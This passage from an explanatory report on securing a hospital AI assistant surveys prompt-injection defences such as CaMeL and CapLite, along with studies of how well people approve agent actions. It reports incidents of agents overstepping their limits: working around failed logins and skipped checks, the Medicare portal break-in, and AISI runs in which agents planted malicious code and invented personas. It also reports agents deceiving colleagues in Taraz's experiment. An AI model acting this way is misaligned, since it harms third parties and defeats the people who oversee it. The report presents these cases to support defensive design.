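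Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, chaining agents in this way always creates such a hole if any tool returns untrusted data. They fix this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo adapted to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and never with the fix. The 12.9% is an average across five models, and most of the successful attacks were against the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would add to a strong model facing adaptive attacks.

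A hospital that buys a scheduling agent from one supplier and a messaging agent from another could have a security gap between them, even if each is secure when tested alone. The hospital needs to check whether data keeps its labels when it passes between the agents, or else treat everything one agent receives from the other as untrusted.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks a tool call only when the program reaches it, and by then the agent may have done part of the task. Because the whole program is written before any of it runs, software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a map of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planning model gets a description of the problem and tries again.

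Of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could fully check 22 in this way. The others depend at least partly on facts that are known only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's policies for single calls can't easily express. A hospital could require every plan to include a step asking a nurse for approval before the assistant sends a reply that mentions a dose, or require every urgent case the assistant opens to end with a handover to a person. The check establishes that the plan includes the approval step, but it can't establish that the nurse reads the reply.

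In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately made unsafe, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't measure how often it would matter.

### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL had modest drawbacks, but later measurements by other teams are less favourable. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports one set of these measurements, taken mostly on small models that an organisation could run on its own machines.

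| Test | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, AgentDojo | 84% without CaMeL, 77% with it |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, professional tasks shared among several agents | 21.6 percentage points lower on average, 13.4 for the two strongest of five models |
| Garby and colleagues, AgentDojo's banking tasks | 67% and 71% for two models with policies off, 38% for both with policies on |
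| Xu and colleagues, AgentDojo, 15 open models | 59% without CaMeL, 25% with it |

Weak models lose more performance because they have to write a correct program without seeing the data. With one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, 68% of runs ended without a working program. Stronger models should continue to reduce this part of the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured only this part, since they ran CaMeL without any policies.

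Even a better model can't complete every task under the policies, because some tasks require what the policies forbid. AgentDojo's banking tasks include reading a bill and paying it, which means using an outsider's text to determine where money goes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, and CaMeL and their extension each blocked 17.

How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness therefore depends on the work. In Costa and colleagues' classification, an agent could plan 95% of the email, calendar and file tasks without looking at untrusted content, but only about 56% of the banking tasks. Much of a hospital assistant's routine work is probably closer to the office tasks. A hospital can check this by counting how many of a few hundred past requests require a patient's message or an outside letter to determine the recipient or the action.

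In return, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks. Xu and colleagues counted 20 successes in 13,935 attempts, compared with 2,322 against unprotected agents. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a higher success rate on attacks generated for the paper to fill gaps in existing benchmarks. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against CaMeL and 17.5% without a defence, while CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. All the paper's published rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have included as few as 40 attacks, and the 2.5% may be a single success.

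An organisation can recover some of the lost tasks by allowing exceptions. Garby and colleagues built an agent and used a proof checker to prove that its label tracking was correct. They let the agent's planning model mark in advance a particular untrusted value that may be treated as trusted. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking runs, and across three models the attack succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot reveal this kind of swap, because a forged bill gets the same label as a genuine one that arrives by the same route.

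Who writes the policies also matters. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a system in which the agent's own model writes the policies for each task, and 676 attacks got through. Larger models in the same family let through more attacks, though they might be expected to write better policies. The hospital should therefore have people write the policies for sensitive tools and not let the assistant change them.

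CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, replaces the custom policies with one rule. The agent may send, pay or change something only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that decides who or what the action affects. If a necessary detail is missing, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. The nurse who asked for the appointment letter to be sent didn't type the patient's address, so CapLite would show her the address it had found and wait for her approval. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite completed 28% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, while processing less than a fifth as much text. CapLite doesn't restrict the content of messages, so a planted instruction can still put false advice into a reply to the right patient.

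## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An assistant can do harm even when the user is honest and no document contains malicious instructions. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital assistant to tidy up the clinic's inbox before the weekend. It might exceed the request by closing conversations in which patients are still waiting for an answer. It might misjudge what an action affects, and cancel an apparent duplicate booking that belongs to another patient with the same name. Or it might share accurate information with the wrong person, such as by mentioning the oncology clinic to an employer who has asked for proof that an employee attended an appointment.

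Filters for hostile text don't help in these cases, since there is no hostile text to detect. Tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, also helps less than usual, because the plan comes from the nurse's own request.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three entries from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which usually change a database's structure, on a live production database.

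Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but takes initiative the user would not approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake about the "blast radius" (everything an action will affect), such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy.

Anthropic also adapted five examples from its log. The hospital equivalents in the table are invented.

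| Situation | What the agent did | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Tried to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern | Deletes all messages older than a month |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | Opens a blocked record with a doctor's saved login |
| A user said "cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Cancels the appointment of a patient with a similar name |
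| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared a command to post the script on an outside website | Uploads a lab report to a free file converter |
| A check stopped a software release | Tried again with an option that skips the check | Resubmits a prescription with the allergy check turned off |

The deleted branches and the cancelled job began with vague requests, and the agent filled the gaps with guesses. With the failed login and the skipped check, a control had stopped the agent, which treated it as a technical problem to solve. Working around obstacles is useful when the obstacle is a typing error in a program but dangerous when it is there on purpose, and an agent may not be able to tell which kind it is facing.

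Under Anthropic's rule for such cases, anything the agent chooses on its own, beyond what the request establishes, is unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to clean up branches therefore does not authorise deleting them in bulk, and asking "can we fix this?" does not authorise making the fix. Anthropic has built this rule into a classifier that checks actions before they run.

Other developers' models seem to have similar problems. The AI Incident Database's *openai large language models* page lists reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of a startup founder's home directory, and that the same model deleted an engineer's production database during local testing. Neither these reports nor Anthropic's examples show how often agents overstep, because they don't include the number of tasks that went well.

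### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes it as an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had access to the internet but no account on the site.

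Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file.

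OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, that the portal held non-sensitive statistics, and that nobody at that stage believed the agent had accessed personal information. Investigators were still checking which other government systems the incident had affected.

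The known damage was small, but when one source was closed to the agent, it looked for another and then broke in. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone asked it to. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Albanese said the agent had tried different techniques to get the information it was looking for.

The government learned of the breach only in September, mainly because OpenAI took so long to find and report it:

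- OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. It found the incident in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened.
- OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
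- Services Australia had not raised the alarm itself. Its staff found the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and criticised the delay and OpenAI's use of a general mailbox. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites "during internal training and evaluation" and admitted that it should have responded better. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also apologised to members of parliament.

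The case shows a weakness in lists of approved destinations. If OpenAI had limited its internal agent to a list that included the portal, the agent could still have broken in through the public page. A tool that could only request the portal's standard reports, with software checking each request, would have given the agent much less opportunity to break in. The case does not show how likely a hospital's own assistant is to do something similar, because a hospital would normally buy a product with more safeguards than this agent had.

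### The AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

A month later, agents targeted people as well as websites while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world.

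These numbers don't give a rate that a hospital could use. AISI had told the agents to solve a hacking challenge, deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because the need for that instruction had not been clear. The runs also influenced one another, since one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

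A hospital can learn from AISI's explanation, which is that the agents acted as they did to complete their task. In some runs, an error in the instructions had made the task look impossible without exceeding its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, though some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. A hospital might create a similar problem by requiring an assistant to answer every message within an hour when it cannot open half of the records it needs. AISI now checks more carefully that agents can complete its tasks in the intended way.

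Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) point out in *Trilemma* that the largest incidents of 2026 involved agents that already had an adversarial task, such as a hacking test. In the one exception they mention, from August, a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured interface. He had not asked it to do that, and it could not undo the cancellation. The Medicare agent also had a harmless assignment. These two cases are closer to a hospital's situation than AISI's test is, although they did less damage than the worst of AISI's runs could have done.

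### Contextual integrity

An assistant can stay within its task and its access rights and still violate someone's privacy. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the setting in which people shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it was shared.

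A patient might tell her family doctor how much she drinks. The doctor can appropriately pass this on to a liver specialist, because patients expect doctors to share information needed for treatment. But if the doctor's letter to her employer includes the same information, it violates her privacy, even though the information is true and the doctor was allowed to know it.

Access rights only partly determine what information should be shared. A physiotherapist may be entitled to read a patient's whole file, but a referral about the patient's knee should not mention a miscarriage. The reader lists in Microsoft's FIDES would allow a referral that mentioned it, because the physiotherapist is a permitted reader.

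Models can often identify privacy violations when asked about them, but still commit them while carrying out tasks. In 2024, Shao and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called PrivacyLens. GPT-4 leaked sensitive details in about 26% of cases when it carried out tasks, even with instructions to protect privacy, although it did much better when asked directly whether sharing was acceptable. GPT-4 is an old model, but a hospital should still test what its assistant writes during real tasks as well as how it answers questions about confidentiality.

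### Honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task

In November 2026, Taraz and colleagues published an experiment in which an agent could not be honest, keep a secret and get its user what she wanted all at once. They simulated a company's Slack workspace, where four employees had each left their agent to divide up the coming work. One of two tasks had to go to Bob and either Alice or Carol. Both women had told colleagues in confidence, in private messages, that they refused to work with Bob because he had harassed them and made sexist comments. The agent chairing the discussion kept asking anyone who turned down a task for the real obstacle, in a channel Bob could read.

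Alice's agent could invent a reason, reveal the true one, decline to explain, or give in and accept the task with Bob. The main results come from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model had ten runs, and each run had one agent for Alice and one for Carol, making 140 agents in total.

Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 misled their colleagues, either by making a false claim or by presenting a true but irrelevant consideration as the real reason. For example, an agent might say that Alice was especially well suited to the other task, although her messages showed that she was unprepared for it. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that it was not false.

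The share of agents that revealed the secret depended strongly on their instructions:

| Instruction about confidentiality | Agents that revealed the preference |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| General: do not reveal or hint at what the employee shared privately | 29% |
| Strong and specific: do not disclose personal information or preferences | 1% |

An agent counted as revealing the preference if it named Bob as the reason, even if it did not mention the harassment.

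Most runs ended without a valid division of the work, because neither employee's agent gave in. Some agents also offered unauthorised favours on their employee's behalf, such as help with a review.

The experiment shows what agents do under this kind of pressure, but it doesn't measure how often they lie in ordinary office work. Taraz and colleagues designed the conflict so that no option satisfied every demand. A language model judged which statements were deceptive, and the agents often remarked that they might be in a test. Most importantly for choosing safeguards, the experiment ruled out the sensible step of asking Alice. Each woman's agent had orders not to wait for her approval, and the researchers told the agents not to hand the decision to anyone else.

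A hospital could create the same conflict by accident. Suppose a patient has asked the hospital not to tell her husband about her HIV treatment, and he writes from his own account to ask why she needs to come in again. If the assistant must answer every question fully and also protect confidentiality, it may invent a routine check-up. A filter for leaked data wouldn't catch the lie, because it contains nothing confidential. The assistant could honestly reply that the hospital can't discuss another patient's appointments, which would reveal nothing about her treatment, but the hospital has to tell it that this answer is acceptable.

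### Explicit scope

The hospital can start by describing the task more precisely. Persistent attackers get past written rules, but an honest nurse isn't trying to, so the rules are more useful here. The fall in disclosure from 71% to 1% suggests that a specific instruction can be very effective, at least for keeping a secret.

"Tidy up the inbox" leaves the assistant to decide what counts as untidy. A better request is: "Mark a message as answered if a clinician has replied to it and the patient hasn't written since. Don't delete or cancel anything. If you can't open a record, leave the message and tell me." This specifies which messages to change, the one change allowed, and what to do if the assistant is blocked. The last instruction matters because the Medicare agent and several of Anthropic's agents went wrong just after something blocked them.

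Precise instructions cannot correct an assistant's factual mistakes. If the nurse allows the assistant to cancel duplicate appointments and it mistakes two patients for the same person, it will cancel a real appointment and report that it followed her instructions.

### Narrower access

The limits that contain a hijacked agent also contain an overeager or mistaken one. For example, an agent can't alter a production database if its login works only on a test copy. AISI is building finer controls on internet access for its own tests because it has concluded that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits voluntarily.

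Narrow access also helps keep accurate information from going to the wrong person. For the employer's letter, software can fill in a template with the patient's name and the date and time of the appointment, without giving the model any clinical details. This works for routine letters, but a referral needs some of the medical history. Choosing which parts to include takes judgement, so a clinician should read the referral before it goes out.

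### Reversible actions

If an action is easy to undo, a mistake does less harm. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files in the user's project folder without a further check, partly because people can review those edits in the project's version history. A hospital can have its assistant archive messages instead of deleting them, keep the previous version of anything it changes, and hold outgoing replies for ten minutes so that staff can stop them.

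Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects outside the software. The assistant can restore a cancelled appointment in the calendar, but by then another patient may have taken the slot. A disclosure cannot be undone once someone has read it, so an undo button does little to protect privacy.

### Stopping to ask

When it is unclear whether the user has authorised an action, the agent should ask before it acts. The agent's own sense of doubt is a poor trigger, because an agent that mistakes a real patient's booking for a duplicate sees no reason to ask. Ordinary software can detect many of the situations in which authority is likely to be missing:

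- The user did not name the record or appointment that the action would change.
- The action would affect more than one patient.
- The system has just refused the agent access to something it needs.
- A message would go to someone outside the patient's care team.

When the assistant asks for approval, its question should describe the effect of the action as well as its purpose. A nurse who says yes to "Shall I finish tidying up?" doesn't know which actions she is approving. If the assistant instead asks "Cancel Maria Lopez's appointment at 10.40 on Tuesday?", she has a chance to notice that she has two patients of that name. If nobody answers, the assistant should leave the appointment alone and carry on with the rest of the inbox.

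## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

In tests, most people approved most of the dangerous actions they were shown. Asking for approval can still prevent mistakes, because the person asked may have information that isn't in the agent's context. A nurse may know that two patients share a name, or that a patient doesn't want calls at work. Approval can also stop an attack that got past every filter, because the nurse sees the proposed action whatever caused it. But she has to read the request, be able to tell from it what will happen, and refuse if something is wrong.

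### Approval fatigue

Most requests are harmless, so people get used to approving them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all harmless requests. But many users skip at least some reviews. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

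Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with repeated permission requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people who use AI agents about their habits before a usability test. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, while the other 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so an organisation shouldn't take them as a sign of growing trust.

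Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request that doesn't show what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Public reports over-represent failures, so these counts don't show how often approval works. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), though, most approval requests in commercial products show only a one-line command.

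### Automation bias

People also make mistakes when they are rested and have the facts available. One cause is automation bias, which can lead them to disregard evidence that contradicts a system's suggestion. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who monitored a simulated flight with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without the aid.

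*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a nurse approves a dose that doesn't match the chart on her screen. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when a nurse never opens an urgent message that the assistant has mislabelled. Approval requests can't prevent omission errors, because the assistant only requests approval for actions it proposes.

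Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

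Another study tested almost exactly the task that reviewers of a hospital assistant would do. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study was small and simulated, but the doctors were working in their own field and had only 18 drafts to read. Staff at BJC HealthCare and WashU, who review every AI draft, have to catch errors across far more messages.

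### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest test of approval requests so far is Anthropic's, from August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request didn't run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

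143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

That decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can also explain only part of the failure, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session.

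With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The set-up creates more doubt, because testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. But testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the test to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, but agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour.

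The test also doesn't show how well a specialist would review a few important decisions with enough time for each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Noticing a compromised assistant

An attacker who controls an agent can also use it to deceive the person reviewing its actions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine scenarios. In one scenario, hidden text in a CV changed an agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, an email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

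After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having perceived the attack, and anyone who also correctly described how it worked as having identified it. Among participants who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it.

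The 8.6% matters more for approval, because a nurse who finds a request odd can refuse it and call a colleague without knowing how the attack works. The security team needs that explanation but can look for it afterwards. The 8.6% may be too high, since it includes people who were merely unsure and had just heard a question that hinted at a problem. However, the participants were trying to finish a task and nobody had asked them to approve or reject anything, so the figure doesn't measure how often people miss dangerous actions when asked to approve them.

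Only 24% of participants who got the general warning noticed the attack. In a second group, which saw a small reminder beside every answer, 20.0% noticed it. A third group had to acknowledge a dialogue box before continuing whenever the agent produced suspicious output, and only 25.0% of them noticed the attack.

The interruption helped most where people could easily check the output. The share who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% with the general warning to 50% with the interruption in a web-search task, and from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter task. In the email task, which required more checking, it rose from 9.3% to 15%. The groups within each task were small, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

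Knowing that a task was risky helped little. Participants rated the medical task, in which a tampered questionnaire distorted an agent's report, as the most serious of the nine, but only 7.3% noticed the attack. People's confidence in their own ability to spot problems made no measurable difference either. Participants who had missed an attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which some took as a sign that the system was protecting them.

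### How a permitted step can complete a forbidden task

Sometimes every detail in an approval request is correct but the action is still forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

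The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know that the agent put the entries in the file at an earlier step, and connect this to the user's original restriction. A request that shows only the next step includes neither the earlier step nor the restriction.

The same thing could happen in a hospital without an attacker. Suppose a nurse tells the assistant to send an insurer the dates of a patient's visits and nothing else. The assistant finds the dates in the consultation notes, copies whole paragraphs into visits.pdf, and asks, "Send visits.pdf to the insurer?" The question appears to match the nurse's request, so she will probably say yes.

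### Four approval screens

In November 2026 Hossain and colleagues published a test of whether a better approval screen would help people catch unsafe requests. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four screen designs and asked each person to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
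|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The precise details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | Also the user's original instruction and every earlier step, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

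In the invoice example, the consequence screen quoted the user's restriction, named the file and the recipient, and stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". The reviewer could open the recorded steps behind that statement, but still had to decide whether sending the file would break the restriction, because the screen didn't show this.

About three quarters of the improvement over the plain prompt came from giving people the facts. The further gain from rearranging them is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided somewhat faster with the consequence screen than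 with the log. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with both the consequence screen and the log.

These rates wouldn't apply in a hospital, where unsafe requests would be much rarer. People using the consequence screen refused 14.2% of harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, a nurse who kept refusing at that rate would refuse about 142 harmless requests for every unsafe one she saw. She would soon learn to approve more readily, and would then probably miss more unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

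A consequence screen also depends on software that can work out the consequence. The study with volunteers assumed that every statement on the screen was correct. In a separate test, the team's monitoring software recognised 107 of 120 forbidden actions, and a reviewer who trusts the screen could easily approve the ones it misses. When the team let the software block actions itself, the share of attacked runs in which a forbidden action went through fell from 43% to 5% with one small open model and from 48% to 6% with another. So software that can tell an action is forbidden should block it without asking anyone.

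### What a request should show

For the visit dates, the nurse should see something like this:

- **Your instruction:** "Send the insurer the dates of the visits, nothing else."
- **Action:** email visits.pdf, two pages, with a button to open it
- **Recipient:** the insurer's claims department, at the address in the hospital's directory
- **Source:** the file contains text from the consultation notes of 3 March and 9 June
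- **Can you undo this?** No

Ordinary software should fill in these details from its own record of what the assistant did, because a hijacked model can describe the action as harmless if it writes the description itself. The approval must apply only to the version the nurse saw. If the assistant changes the attachment or the recipient afterwards, the software must request approval again.

The line about undoing the action follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that requests should show whether the user can recover from a mistake. One person interviewed for the paper had refused several requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusal. When the nurse refuses to send the file, the assistant should stop and ask what she wants changed, rather than look for another way to get the file to the insurer.

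"Always Allow" is a dangerous option on an approval screen, because people choose it to stop being asked. A narrower permission, such as one to send appointment dates to a particular insurer, does less damage if someone grants it without thinking. *Options, Not Clicks* found in a usability test that people chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the screen was designed to offer them.

### Ask rarely

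In the experiment, people using the consequence screen took a median of 33 seconds to decide. At that rate, nurses at a hospital that received 14,000 patient messages a day would need about 16 eight-hour shifts a day to approve the replies. The plain prompt would take half as long, but people using it approved more than half of the unsafe requests. A hospital that asks nurses to approve every reply will therefore tend to get quick approvals, however good its screen is.

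Cutting the number of requests isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of those seven. For another group, a model handled routine actions and passed on only ten, including all seven that went too far. That group approved 46.1% of the same seven. Both groups had fewer requests than in a working day, so the experiment doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic saw after 50 requests.

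Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a fifth of those who reviewed every action let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both actions as overreach because neither was part of the task.

A third group first set its own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action, yet felt no less in control. Yan had recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Still, a hospital shouldn't expect nurses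 to solve the problem by writing their own rules. It has to settle the clear cases itself, so that software allows or blocks them without asking.

The assistant can also stop producing work that nobody needs to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied a large health system in New York City where software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. If the software had first filtered out the messages that needed no answer, it would have spared staff much of the reading.

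Changes that can wait can go into a single review at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less input from the user, and the agent succeeded as often as before. The system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. A hospital assistant could prepare a week's calendar changes for a nurse to check together, but the nurse would need to approve each message to a patient separately before it went out. The batch should be short enough to read, or the nurse may check the first few changes and accept the rest. One participant in Li and colleagues' study described doing this with an agent's output.

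### Approve plans as well as steps

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about a plan. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, and the user sees it before spending time on the work. But a user can reject a plan because she prefers another method, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. To find that out, someone would have to repeat Anthropic's test with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

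A nurse can at least correct a misunderstanding more easily at the planning stage. If the assistant's plan for tidying the inbox includes "close all conversations older than a week", she can remove that line before any patient is left without an answer. If she approved the closures one by one, she might never notice that they follow from a bad rule.

Approving a plan can't replace approving the important steps, because some details emerge only during the work. When the nurse approves "send the visit dates to the insurer", the file doesn't exist yet, so she can't know that it will contain consultation notes. An agent may also read a planted instruction after she has approved its plan. Software therefore has to hold the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does, and request approval again when a step would disclose information or can't be undone.

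### Test the reviewers

A hospital can measure how well its staff catch dangerous actions by planting test cases among the real requests, as Anthropic did. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. A test case might be a reply that contains another patient's blood result, or a request to send a correct letter to the wrong clinic. The software must not carry out a test case that a reviewer approves, and it should tell her afterwards what she missed.

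Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which requests are tests. The hospital should record when in the shift each test case appeared, since the results may get worse as the day goes on. It should also record how many harmless requests the same people refuse, because a nurse who refused everything would catch every test case but be no use as a reviewer.

The hospital needs more than a handful of test cases, because reviewers who catch all of 30 independent cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 10%. Planting many more at once would make dangerous requests seem common and probably keep reviewers more alert than usual, so the hospital should spread the cases over several months. If reviewers miss half of them, approval stops only about half of such actions, and the hospital has to decide whether the assistant should be able to propose them at all.

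## Can a second model do the approving?

Developers have begun letting a second model review an agent's actions because a model doesn't tire after 50 approval requests. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic published the design in March 2026 and made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

### How auto mode decides

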